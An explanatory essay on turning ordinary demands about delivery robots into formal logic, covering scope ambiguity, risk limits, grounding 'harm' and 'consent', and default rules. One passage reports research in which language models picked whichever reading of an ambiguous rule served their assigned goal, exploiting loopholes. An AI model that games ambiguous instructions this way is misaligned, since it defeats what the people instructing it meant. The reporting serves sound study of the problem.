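Most people would probably take "Robots must not enter the crossing and the playground" to ban both places. "Don't drink and drive" has much the same form, though, and it only bans the combination. For a single delivery, the ban on both places is

G ∀r (¬OnCrossing(r) ∧ ¬InPlayground(r))

and the ban on the combination is

∀r ¬(F OnCrossing(r) ∧ F InPlayground(r))

A robot that uses the crossing and then drives straight to its customer breaks the ban on both places but not the ban on the combination. The residents might want the combination ban if, for example, children follow robots from the playground to the road.

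Time makes a third formula possible, and it is the one that a hasty translator might well write:

G ∀r ¬(OnCrossing(r) ∧ InPlayground(r))

If the crossing and the playground don't overlap, every robot, even one that spends all day in the playground, satisfies the requirement that no robot is ever in both places at once. A verifier would easily prove that the requirement holds.

The scope of a "not" has affected how long people spend in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) concerned a law that lets judges go below the minimum sentence for some drug offences if, among other things, the defendant "does not have" (A) more than four points for past crimes, (B) an earlier three-point offence "and" (C) an earlier two-point violent offence. Mark Pulsifer, who faced at least 15 years, had A and B but not C. He met this condition if the law meant ¬(A ∧ B ∧ C), as he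 argued, but not if it meant ¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C, as the government argued. Four federal appeals courts had adopted the government's reading and three had adopted Pulsifer's.

The Supreme Court held that grammar permits both readings, and decided 6–3 for the government based on the list's content. Anyone with both B and C has at least five points and therefore also has A. A would therefore have no effect on Pulsifer's reading, and the majority doubted that lawmakers would write such a condition. Pulsifer's reading would also have disqualified a defendant with one three-point offence and one two-point violent offence, but not someone with several violent three-point offences.

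Software could use the argument about the useless condition. A solver can check whether deleting part of a formula changes what the formula allows. If it doesn't, the translator has probably chosen the wrong scope. This check would flag the formula about being in two places at once, because deleting the whole formula doesn't change what any robot may do. It wouldn't help choose between the other two formulas, since both restrict the robots.

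"Not" and "a" can also apply in either order. "The robots must not block an exit" normally means they must leave every exit free. It could also mean they must leave one particular exit free, perhaps the fire door. If a parcel robot blocks the back door while the fire door stays clear, it violates only the normal reading.

### "Must" with "if"

English usually fixes the relative scope of "must" and "not". "Robots must not wait" forbids waiting, while a speaker lifting a duty to wait says "need not". Other ways of making a demand also fix the scope of negation. Kiss and Pafel (2017), in *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, point out that "I demand that no one marry you" cannot mean "I do not demand that anyone marry you".

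With "if", English is less helpful. Write O(…) for "it is obligatory that …". "If a child is near, the robot must stop" can then mean either of these:

ChildNear → O(Stopped)

O(ChildNear → Stopped)

In the first formula, a child's presence creates a duty to stop. In the second, the robot always has a duty to make the "if … then" statement true, which it can do by stopping or by making sure no child is near.

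Specifications for a verifier usually contain no O, because the whole formula is what the system must satisfy. The difference can survive in the timing. Suppose the robot has one second to react. The duty to stop becomes

G ∀r (ChildNear(r) → F[0,1] Stopped(r))

so that once a child has come near, the robot has to stop within a second, whatever the child does next. The duty to make the conditional true becomes

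G ∀r F[0,1] (ChildNear(r) → Stopped(r))

which says that the robot is never beside a child and still moving for more than a second at a stretch. The formulas differ only in where the time interval stands. (Intervals are easy to misplace, and *ClarifySTL* has an example of one with the wrong anchor.)

If a child steps out of a doorway and the robot curves away without stopping, so that the child is out of range 0.8 seconds later, the robot has broken the duty to stop but kept the conditional true. Many residents would be happy with that manoeuvre, but the same formula also allows the robot to blast its siren so that the child runs out of range within 0.8 seconds, which they would be less happy with.

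Both formulas allow the operator to fit robots with a shrill tone that keeps children away all day. No child is then ever near, so the "if" part is always false and both formulas hold. If the residents object, they need another rule, because no choice of scope forbids the tone.

### "Can"

"People can always stop the robot" sounds like the most reassuring of the residents' demands, and it is probably the easiest to weaken by accident. An engineer might translate it as a promise about the stop button:

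G (Pressed(r) → F[0,2] Stopped(r))

Whenever somebody presses the button, the robot stops within two seconds. Another engineer might take "can" to mean that stopping is possible. With E for "there is at least one possible course of events in which", the formula is

G E F[0,2] Stopped(r)

What the residents presumably want is control, meaning that a person has some way of acting that guarantees a stop. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, work with a logic made for such statements, alternating-time temporal logic. It describes the world as a game. At each step every agent, human or robot, picks one of its available actions, and together the picks determine the next state. A strategy for person p fixes p's action for every history that the game could have had so far. The formula ⟨⟨p⟩⟩ φ is true if p has at least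 one strategy such that φ holds in every course of events that can follow while p sticks to it, whatever the others do. The demand becomes

G ⟨⟨p⟩⟩ F[0,2] Stopped(r)

The basic logic has no time limits in seconds, but timed extensions do. The strategy operator has its own scope order: there is a strategy under which the robot stops in every outcome. The possibility formula requires only one outcome in which the robot stops, and the robot's own cooperation may bring that outcome about.

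| Robot | Button formula | Possibility formula | Strategy formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can reach the button, and it always works | True | True | True |
| The button is behind a locked panel | True | True | False |
| The software ignores the button when a delivery is urgent | False | True | False |

The locked panel satisfies the button formula because nobody ever presses the button. Any robot that has working brakes and is free to use them satisfies the possibility formula, even if it has no button.

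The strategy formula still leaves open who "people" are. If each person must be able to stop the robot alone, the formula needs ∀p in front of ⟨⟨p⟩⟩. If people only need to be able to stop it together, the brackets contain the whole group. A robot that stops only when two people press buttons at opposite ends of it satisfies the group formula but not the individual one, because a pedestrian alone with it cannot stop it.

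A person can also have a strategy without knowing it. If the robot stops for anyone who types 4930 on a keypad, then every passer-by has a strategy for stopping it, and the formula is true even if the operator has told nobody the code. A demand for control that people can use would have to mention knowledge, and Aruta and colleagues leave requirements about knowledge for later work.

### One in a million, for each person or for the town

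"The risk of injuring anyone must stay below one in a million" depends on whether "anyone" stands outside or inside the probability. Fix the period at a year, and let Hurt(p) mean that a robot injures person p during that year. The limit for each person is

∀p Pr(Hurt(p)) < 0.000001

and the limit for the town is

Pr(∃p Hurt(p)) < 0.000001

Suppose the town has 10,000 people, each with an independent risk of getting hurt of just under one in a million. The probability that nobody gets hurt is about (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99%. The probability that somebody gets hurt is therefore about 1%, roughly ten thousand times the town-wide limit.

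Whether or not the risks are independent, the chance that somebody gets hurt is at most the sum of the individual risks, which is again 1%. It can be much lower. If the only danger were a single accident that injured everyone at once, the chance that somebody gets hurt would equal each person's risk, and the two limits would amount to the same requirement. To guarantee the town-wide limit without knowing how the risks are connected, the engineers would have to keep each person's risk below one in ten billion.

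Both limits make sense. A resident deciding whether to walk to the shops cares about the personal limit, and a mayor who has to answer for every accident cares about the town-wide one. The insurer's low-risk formula leaves a similar gap because its probability falls within the scope of "for every manoeuvre", so it limits the risk of each manoeuvre but not their combined risk.

### Choosing a reading and listing both

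Software that puts such choices to residents needs a list of the readings, but language models learned to guess the most likely reading before they learned to list them all. Kamath and colleagues gave models 153 sentences for which most people prefer the same reading. Each sentence came with two statements, each consistent with only one reading. GPT-4 picked the statement that matched the preferred reading 98% of the time, and human participants did so 90% of the time. The score somewhat overstates the model's ability to interpret the sentences. When Kamath and colleagues removed the sentence and left only the two statements, GPT-4 still picked the right one 75% of the time, because that statement was often more plausible.

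Their other experiment tested whether models are sensitive to the second reading. "Bachi usually meets two professors" can continue with "He likes those two professors" if the pair is always the same, or with "It's a different pair each time" if it isn't. If a model is sensitive to both readings, one of these continuations should be much less probable after a similar sentence that has only one reading. Most models showed this shift, and one version of GPT-3.5 showed it on all 29 test sentences. The researchers did not ask the models to state both readings.

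*Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) did test that. Its data set, AmP, pairs each ambiguous sentence with two logical formulas. When the prompts contained the building blocks for both formulas but no example of the ambiguity itself, a model's five most probable outputs almost never included both formulas. When the prompt included examples of both readings, some models reproduced the mixture of readings quite accurately, so they could write either formula but needed a hint that there were two.

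*AMBROSIA*, a benchmark of database questions by Saparina and Lapata (2024), shows the same gap. One of its 501 questions with ambiguous scope is "What activities does each gym offer?", which could mean a separate list for each gym or only the activities that all the gyms offer. The models were told to write a query for every interpretation. The best of them, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, found both interpretations for only 2.9% of the scope questions, although it answered 90% of the unambiguous versions correctly. More than 80% of the interpretations it got right were of the separate-list kind.

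These models are now old, as are the seven that *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) compared with native speakers and learners of English and Chinese. This study also tested which reading the models preferred, not whether they could list both. Each sentence followed a story that fitted one reading, and the study measured the probability the model assigned to the sentence after each story. For "Every child climbed a tree", most models preferred the surface reading, as people do. For "A child climbed every tree", people also prefer the surface reading, in which one child climbed all the trees, but the models that distinguished the readings leaned towards a different child for each tree. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

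The human results may be more useful to the town. English speakers found inverse readings harder than surface readings, but they found them more acceptable in English than Chinese speakers did in Chinese. The same demand may therefore have different possible readings in different languages, and a question based on the English sentence could puzzle some residents.

The 2026 data set from Aruta and colleagues comes closest to the residents' "can". Two experts wrote 1,100 sentences about what agents can guarantee, with formulas in the strategy logic. If a sentence has both a distributive and a collective reading, a model must produce both formulas to get credit. On 218 test sentences, the best fine-tuned model, a small one with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.84 in accuracy. The best prompted model, GPT-5.4 with a few examples, scored 0.86. The difference is well within the margin of error.

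However, most of those sentences have only one reading. On the 31 that have two, the fine-tuned model scored 0.63 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.68, against 0.85 to 0.88 for the leading models on the rest. The typical mistake was to give only one of the two formulas or to blend them. Both scores are far above the 2.9% in AMBROSIA, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. With only 31 sentences, they could easily be off by 0.17 either way. Current models may also do better, because Aruta and colleagues allowed no step-by-step reasoning and stronger models have since come out.

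The reference answers are open to doubt as well. For "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area", the data set lists one formula in which each rover can keep itself safe and another in which the rovers can do so as a team. The appendix to the same paper instead lists the readings that each rover can avoid some hazardous area, possibly a different one for each, and that there is one hazardous area every rover can avoid. A model that listed the appendix's readings would not match the reference formulas. If experts cataloguing the readings of a sentence produce two different lists, a program's list may also omit the reading that a resident had in mind.

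A model that recognises two readings may choose the one that suits its goal. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to minimise a client's tax under rules of the form "A and B or C". For a client who met only condition C, the rule applied if the brackets went around "A and B", but not if they went around "B or C". Choi and colleagues then swapped the tax rates, so that a model that always placed the brackets the same way would gain nothing on average. Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the models that tended to place the brackets wherever they gave the lower tax.

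A delivery robot could also choose the more convenient reading of "Use the pavement only if it is dry and empty or a supervisor agrees". If the pavement is icy and a supervisor agrees, the robot can proceed under "(dry and empty) or a supervisor agrees" but must wait under "dry and (empty or a supervisor agrees)". A robot trying to deliver quickly has a reason to choose the first. Any town that gives its robots the sentence instead of a formula runs this risk.

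The prompt set the goals in these experiments, and several models did not exploit the loopholes, but those that did were not simply misreading the request. In another test, Choi and colleagues told Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) to keep as many objects as possible while complying with users. When users asked for "some" of the objects, it gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, although in a separate test it always recognised that the user wanted more than one.

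## Tying "person", "harm" and "consent" to measurable variables

Even if a formula uses "every" and "not" correctly, a verifier cannot evaluate a symbol such as Injured(p) until someone defines it in terms of the world model's variables. Grounding means tying an ordinary word to those variables.

The demand that a robot move aside if it blocks the pavement is an easy first example. The engineer chooses the positions of the robot, the wall and the kerb as variables. The engineer then uses these to define Gap(r), the width of the widest free passage beside robot r, and defines Blocks(r) as true if Gap(r) is less than 0.9 metres. Finally, the engineer shows residents pictures of parked robots, asks which ones block the pavement, and compares the answers with the definition.

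The comparison can show that a threshold is wrong or that the model lacks a variable. If residents say that a robot leaving a one-metre gap blocks the pavement because a double buggy won't fit, the threshold is too low and raising it will fix the mistake. But they may also see two pictures with a 1.5-metre gap and call the pavement blocked only in the one where ice covers the gap. No threshold can reproduce both answers, because Gap(r) has the same value in both pictures, so the model needs a variable for the state of the ground.

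Every extra variable makes the model harder to build and verify. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for enough detail to express the specification in the setting where the system will work, not for a complete model of the world.

### Borderline cases

"Blocks" is as vague as "near", so residents will hesitate over some widths however good the pictures are. The threshold has to fall somewhere in that range, and any choice has drawbacks. If it is 90 centimetres, a robot that leaves 89 breaks the rule and one that leaves 91 doesn't, though no pedestrian would notice the difference, and a small sensor error can change the result. A fleet optimised to use as much of the pavement as the rule permits will also leave gaps of exactly 90 centimetres all over town, so borderline cases that used to be rare will become common.

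A graded predicate avoids the sudden jump. Instead of deciding which distances count as "near" the playground, the town can let the speed limit depend on the distance:

G ∀r (Speed(r) ≤ 0.5 + 0.05 × Distance(r))

Speed is in metres per second and Distance is in metres from the playground. The limit is 0.5 at the gate and 2.2 (about 5 miles per hour) at 34 metres. The town still has to choose two numbers, but a one-metre error in distance changes the limit by only 0.05 metres per second. A graded limit is less useful where the robot must either act or not, such as when deciding whether to call an ambulance.

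The town could also set a conservative threshold at the distance where even the most cautious resident would no longer say "near", perhaps 100 metres. Dalrymple and colleagues describe such predicates as sufficient for safety but not necessary. They also forbid harmless behaviour, since robots would have to crawl along streets from which nobody can see the playground. One of the more extreme examples Dalrymple and colleagues give is an AI with no incentive to influence any part of the outside world, which would be of little use for delivering parcels.

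### Who counts as a person, and what the robot detects

The phrase "for every person p" leaves two choices unstated, one of which is who counts. "Anyone" might or might not include a technician who crawls under a robot to repair it, a thief trying to carry it off, or a driver who brakes hard to avoid it. The residents have to decide this, because better cameras would not resolve it.

The other choice is whether the formula is about people or about what the robot's software recognises as people. Let Detects(r,x) mean that robot r classifies object x as a person. The demand to slow down near people can then become either of these:

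G ∀r ∀p (Near(r,p) → Slow(r))

G ∀r ∀x ((Detects(r,x) ∧ Near(r,x)) → Slow(r))

The robot can evaluate everything in the formula with Detects, but a robot with mud on its camera detects nobody, so it satisfies the formula even when moving at full speed.

The formula about people requires the world model to assume how often the robot fails to detect someone. Extra sensors can make these failures rarer. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two components each fail at most once in n cases and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. A camera and a laser scanner that each miss one person in a thousand would then both miss only one in a million. If fog blocks both sensors, their failures are no longer independent and the proof no longer applies.

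An average miss rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 2% of the people the robot meets use wheelchairs, and it misses one in 25 of them but only one in 5,000 of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is still just under one in a thousand. If "anyone" is to include wheelchair users on equal terms, the assumption has to hold for each group.

For collisions, the engineers can avoid much of the problem by setting a conservative bound that forbids the robot to drive into any object bigger than a shoebox, even if it mistakes a child for a litter bin. This bound is not enough when a rule treats people and things differently, for instance if a robot whose brakes are failing should steer into the bin rather than the child. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can often define safety for the whole vehicle even when they cannot define correctness for the detector. For example,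 they can require that the vehicle not hit a person without specifying which patterns of pixels are a person.

### Harm compared with what?

Under the doctor's no-injury formula, the operator would be in breach if a man leaned on a parked robot because he had a broken leg. To exclude this case, the formula must include the condition that the robot made him worse off, which requires a definition of harm.

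Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes Ben Bradley, who called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. The proposal for the European Union's AI Act still contained more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful".

The most widely accepted definition is a comparison. An action harms someone if they would have been better off had it not happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a number. They compare the action with a default action, which whoever asks about harm has to choose, and use a utility U that states how good each outcome is for the person. When both outcomes are certain,

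harm = max(0, U(outcome of the default action) − U(actual outcome))

When we don't know what the default action would have led to, the harm is the average over the possible outcomes, given everything that did happen. Without the "max", outcomes in which the person would have been worse off would cancel those in which they would have been better off.

Suppose a robot is driving along the pavement towards a man who is looking at his phone. It stops abruptly, as the operator's manual requires, and he trips over it and cuts his eyelid. It would have broken his ankle if it had driven on, but he would have walked past if it had pulled in against the wall. Let U be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.7 for the cut and 0.4 for the broken ankle.

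| Default action | What would have happened to the man | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the manual and stop | The same cut | 0 |
| Drive on | A broken ankle | max(0, 0.4 − 0.7) = 0 |
| Pull in against the wall | Nothing | max(0, 1 − 0.7) = 0.3 |
| Keep robots off this pavement | Nothing | max(0, 1 − 0.7) = 0.3 |

The facts are the same in all four rows, but the operator can use either of the first two to argue that the robot did no harm, and the man can use either of the last two to argue that it did.

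The row with the manual has a weakness that Beckers and colleagues criticise. An agent who performs the default action can never count as causing harm, however badly things turn out. But if a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the doctor has surely harmed the patient by accident. Richens and colleagues reply that the guidelines are the wrong baseline for deciding whether a medicine harmed someone. The natural comparison is with no treatment, while a comparison with standard practice is suitable for deciding whether the doctor was negligent. By the same reasoning, the manual could serve as a baseline for blaming the operator but not for deciding whether the robot hurt anyone.

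Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. This is the level of well-being that the person could expect, and an action harms the person if it meets two conditions:

- The person's actual utility is below the default.
- There is an alternative action such that choosing the actual one instead caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, that alternative would not have left the person worse off. "Caused" has a technical meaning. One tests for it by replacing the action with the alternative in the model, optionally holding other variables at their actual values, and checking whether the better outcome follows.

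In their main example, which resembles the stumble, a self-driving car about to crash into a stationary vehicle steers into the safety fence instead and injures Bob, the driver. If the model's only options are hitting the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but not strictly, because doing nothing would have injured him more severely. Bob says that with a warning he could have steered round the obstacle. If he is right and the model includes the warning as a third option, the car strictly harmed him. Adding the missing value to a variable changes the verdict, so whoever lists the options has a lot of influence over it. Beckers and colleagues claim only to show exactly where the two sides of such a dispute differ, not to settle it.

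### Pre-emption and failing to benefit

Both definitions face the problem of pre-emption. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. Simply comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise implies that the heart attack did him no harm. The operator of a robot that knocks a woman down could likewise claim that the robot did her no harm if a cyclist was about to hit her.

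Beckers and colleagues solve this with a technical definition of "caused". The cannonball did not actually kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion by measuring harm only along chosen causal paths. For the woman, they would count what the robot did to her directly and leave out its effect on the cyclist.

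Each side objects to the other's solution. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and another shoots him because no one attempts one. The officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have worked, so under the definition by Beckers and colleagues the officer is to blame. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can freely choose causal paths can tailor the result.

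That freedom may be unavoidable. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who steals one dollar from Bob, and so prevents another thief from taking two, with a marksman who kills a prisoner painlessly to save him from being tortured to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would probably say that only the thief did harm. Richens and colleagues conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until someone specifies direct harm or total harm, which takes the prevented harm into account. If so, "harm" is ambiguous as well as vague, and a machine could ask a clarifying question to find out which sense a resident means.

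Failing to benefit someone causes a different difficulty. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin would have been better off with the gift, yet hardly anyone would say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues answer that Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so they set his default utility to that of having none. Richens and colleagues set the default action to not giving them. In both replies, whether an act counts as harm depends on expectations. Beckers and colleagues think that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Likewise, a robot that drives past an unconscious man harms him only if people in the town expect robots to call for help, and no sensor can measure that expectation.

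### What a world model needs for harm

Even with an agreed baseline, a model that predicts only how likely each outcome is may not be enough. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have survived without it, so its expected harm compared with no treatment is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while treatment 1's is zero. To distinguish the two treatments, the model has to represent what would have happened to the same patient without treatment.

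Nobody can observe one patient both with and without treatment, so this part of the model rests on assumptions about causes. Sometimes the data still limit how large the harm can be. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with software that narrows down the possible answers for an expert. The software does harm if the expert would have been right without it and is wrong with it. The user sets a limit on average harm, and the method looks for settings that keep harm within that limit. Under certain assumptions, ordinary observations are enough to estimate or bound the average.

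A graded measure of harm also shows how much benefit would be lost by reducing the harm. Richens and colleagues applied theirs to trial data on aripiprazole, a drug that doctors usually want to give at its most effective dose. According to their model, a somewhat lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their yes-or-no definition of harm to amounts and probabilities. Checking the yes-or-no definition can take impractically long in large models, though they expect the models relevant to harm to be small.

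### Consent

If residents demand that robots film people only with their consent, the easiest variable to measure is a tap on "I agree", but on the usual philosophical and legal view, a tap is not enough for valid consent. The person must agree knowingly, freely and with the capacity to decide, so lies, threats and severe drunkenness all make consent invalid.

In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers tested whether ordinary Americans share this view. In one story, a patient would refuse ankle surgery if he had to pay for it himself. The doctor falsely tells him that his insurance will cover it, and he agrees. Ninety-seven respondents rated his consent at an average of 67 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the most common answer was 100. The average was 73 for buyers of a house whose seller had lied about termites, and 82 for a man who let police officers in after they lied about what they were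 looking for. Respondents still disapproved of the lies. When a man falsely told a woman that he was unmarried so that she would sleep with him, they rated the wrongness of his behaviour at 85 and her consent at 77.

When a man got a woman to sleep with him by threatening to reveal her secret, participants rated her consent at 31 on average, compared with 76 for the lie about marriage. People in a pilot test, however, had found the lie and the threat about equally wrong.

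Two results suggest that respondents did not take "consent" to mean simply saying yes. One is the low rating they gave it after a threat. The other comes from a story about a surgeon who corrects a patient's bunion while she is under anaesthetic for another operation. She had either refused the bunion procedure or agreed to it because the surgeon lied about the cost. Respondents thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes if he had lied to get her agreement. However, they rated her consent at only 42 in that version, so they were far from sure that she had given it.

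Some lies did undermine consent, but not necessarily those that mattered most to the person. In another experiment, a volunteer lets a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to be useful. Respondents thought he would care more about whether the students learned anything than about which part of his body the professor examined. Yet a lie about the body part reduced their ratings of consent more. People seem to judge consent by whether he got the activity he agreed to. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (Sommers, 2023) looked for an independent measure of what is essential to an activity. A language test based on the word "by" predicted judgements of consent, but one based on "basically doing" did not.

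Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska found a related gap outside the United States in *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, which surveyed 832 German students and 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States. Respondents were generally more likely to call a lie in a negotiation immoral than to think it should let the victim cancel the contract.

This complicates the last step of grounding, in which the engineer checks a definition against people's judgements. Suppose an operator says its robots film front gardens only to navigate, then sells the pictures to advertisers. Many residents might say that a householder who tapped "I agree" had consented, and a definition fitted to their answers would count this as consent despite the lie. Sommers warns that a survey shows what people think, not what is right or what the law should be. The town has to decide whether the formula should follow the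 survey or a stricter standard under which the lie invalidates consent.

Averages can also mislead. When a man lied about having HIV, respondents' ratings of his partner's consent averaged 49, but the ratings were so spread out that many must have been near 0 or 100. Giving a graded predicate the value 0.49 would represent this as a borderline case, when respondents had opposite opinions or perhaps meant different things by "consent".

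If the town chooses the stricter standard, the world model needs several variables besides the tap:

- **Information.** The model has to contain what the operator told the person and what is true, including how far the permission extends. The journal OBHDP (2025) introduces a study of this problem with the case of Verizon New England, which required employees to carry phones that could track them even away from company property.
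- **Pressure.** An explicit threat is the easy case. In experiments by Sommers and Bohns, summarised by the scholars' network SSN, almost everyone handed over their phone for a search when asked, although far fewer people in a separate sample thought it reasonable to agree. The model should therefore record who asked and what a refusal would have cost. A resident who can get medicine only by robot is not very free to refuse the camera.
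- **Capacity.** Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, compared people who thought a decision through, people who could have done so but didn't bother, and people who were unable to. Only inability made respondents less likely to accept the consent as valid. A model that follows them has to distinguish a toddler from an adult but needn't measure how carefully the adult read the screen. Many philosophers would ask for more.
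- **Withdrawal.** "Has agreed" stays true forever, while "agrees now" can become false. The formula needs the second, along with the time at which permission ended, because a robot needs a moment to switch off its camera. The residents also have to say whether withdrawal means deleting the pictures already taken.

### Proxies and trained networks

With so much to model, engineers will want a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with harm. Richens and colleagues give an example in which a sensible proxy fails. Alice has invested 80 dollars and expects to get back 100 on average, with a wide spread. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a harmless trade that adds 10 dollars to her return whatever happens. An assistant that measures danger by the spread of returns never chooses the trade, whatever weight it gives the spread. If the weight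 is high enough, it reduces or cancels her investment instead. The proxy fails because the spread includes market losses that the assistant did not cause.

A network trained on thousands of labelled scenes could decide the value of Injured(p) instead, and it may handle ordinary cases much better than any short definition. However, the proof is then about the network's output, so a robot that injures a man whose thick coat hides the wound can still satisfy the formula. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss further problems with learning what people want from data. Most data sources, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different answers, the result can depend heavily on assumptions about how the data were produced, and people cannot easily inspect what the network has learned.

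Labels for outcomes also miss the comparison that defines harm. Suppose a system maximises a score based only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is some changed environment in which the system will choose an action that does more harm than another action at least as good for the user. Retraining it there with the same score doesn't help. The theorem doesn't establish how common such environments are, but it suggests that a network should learn to judge what the robot changed as well as whether somebody in the picture is bleeding.

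Another way to avoid defining "harm" is to require that the system never do anything it believes to be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this for chatbots, but note that verifying it would require a reliable way to read a system's beliefs, which is difficult for black-box models. They recommend starting with requirements that are simple to specify, such as AI hardware that provably works only within a set area. The town could similarly restrict the system to a map of permitted streets, since "street" is far easier to define in measurable terms than "harm".

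## Exceptions that nobody states

"Robots must stay off the road" is an easy sentence to ground, because a map shows where the road is. The obvious formula is

G ∀r ¬OnRoad(r)

Suppose an ambulance has to drive over the pavement to get round a broken-down lorry, and a robot is in its way with a wall behind it. The robot can clear the pavement only by rolling into the road. Most residents, including whoever proposed the rule, would want it to do so, but the formula forbids it. Hardly anyone would think of crossing a street as an exception, but the formula forbids that too, so it confines every robot to a single block.

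The residents' rule is defeasible, meaning that it holds in normal cases but has exceptions it does not list. Asking the residents which reading they meant would not reveal the exception for the ambulance, because they never had two readings in mind.

### Rules that give way

Defeasible rules need a logic in which adding a fact can invalidate a conclusion. Classical logic does not allow this, because a valid proof stays valid when someone adds premises. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Suppose every robot currently has a duty to stay off the road, and number 7 is a robot. It follows that number 7 has that duty, and this conclusion still follows if we add the fact that number 7 is blocking an ambulance. If we also add a rule that frees robots from the duty when they block an ambulance, then number 7 both has the duty and does not have it. In classical logic, a contradiction implies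 every statement.

One solution comes from Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, which treats conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default rule has three parts:

Robot(x) : MustStayOff(x) / MustStayOff(x)

In English: if x is a robot, and the known facts are consistent with x having to stay off the road, conclude that x must stay off the road. The exception can be an ordinary classical rule:

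∀x (BlocksAmbulance(x) → ¬MustStayOff(x))

On a quiet morning, nothing contradicts the default's assumption, written between the colon and the slash, so number 7 must stay off the road. When number 7 blocks an ambulance, the classical rule contradicts that assumption. The default then no longer requires number 7 to stay off the road, and no contradiction arises.

Antoniou gives a similar example from German law, which usually expels foreigners who have committed a crime but makes an exception for political refugees. Antoniou adds that a default need not be the most probable conclusion if the alternative could be disastrous, and cites the presumption of innocence. For the same reason, the town could have robots treat every siren as an ambulance's until they learn otherwise.

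The ambulance rule may have exceptions too, for instance when a bus is coming. Suppose the town therefore makes it a default as well:

BlocksAmbulance(x) : ¬MustStayOff(x) / ¬MustStayOff(x)

Each default now blocks the other. Applying the road rule first gives number 7 a duty to stay off the road, and applying the ambulance rule first removes that duty. Default logic accepts either set of conclusions, so the town has to add a priority that ranks the ambulance rule above the road rule. A third default, which keeps robots off the road while a vehicle is approaching, can outrank both. Number 7 may then roll into an empty road but has to wait for a bus to pass. (It still has no duty to move. If the residents want one, they need another rule.)

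Even a complete ranking may not determine what the robot does if a conclusion depends on a chain of rules. Suppose number 7 cannot see the ambulance but hears a siren, and has a default rule that a siren means an ambulance needs the pavement. The town ranks this siren rule lowest, the road rule above it and the ambulance rule highest. The robot can compare the arguments for moving and for staying in at least two ways. The last-link method compares only the final rule in each argument. The ambulance rule ranks above the road rule, so the robot may move. The weakest-link method, in its simplest form, compares the lowest-ranked rule in each argument. The siren rule ranks below the road rule, so the robot stays where it is.

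Engineers can also write the exception into the rule itself, with a predicate for abnormal situations:

G ∀r (¬Abnormal(r) → ¬OnRoad(r))

G ∀r (BlocksAmbulance(r) → Abnormal(r))

A robot in a normal situation must be off the road, and blocking an ambulance is abnormal. Using such rules also requires assuming that situations are normal unless something indicates otherwise. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a principle for this called circumscription. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that it presumes as few abnormalities as the known facts allow. On the quiet morning, nothing suggests number 7 is abnormal, so it must be off the road. When it blocks an ambulance, the road rule no longer restricts it.

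Each rule needs its own "abnormal" predicate. Otherwise an exception that lets a robot enter the road for an ambulance could also let it switch off its lights. People do not always separate exceptions this way. According to *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), they often resist applying a default to an individual they know violates another default.

### What reaches the verifier

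A verifier that works in classical logic cannot use a default rule directly, so engineers have to turn the rule into an ordinary formula. The most direct way is a closed list of exceptions. With ∨ for "or", it could be

G ∀r (OnRoad(r) → (OnCrossing(r) ∨ LetsAmbulancePass(r)))

A robot is on the road only if it is on a crossing or letting an ambulance pass. The engineers can also express priorities in logic. To give approaching vehicles precedence over the ambulance, they replace LetsAmbulancePass(r) with LetsAmbulancePass(r) ∧ ¬VehicleComing(r).

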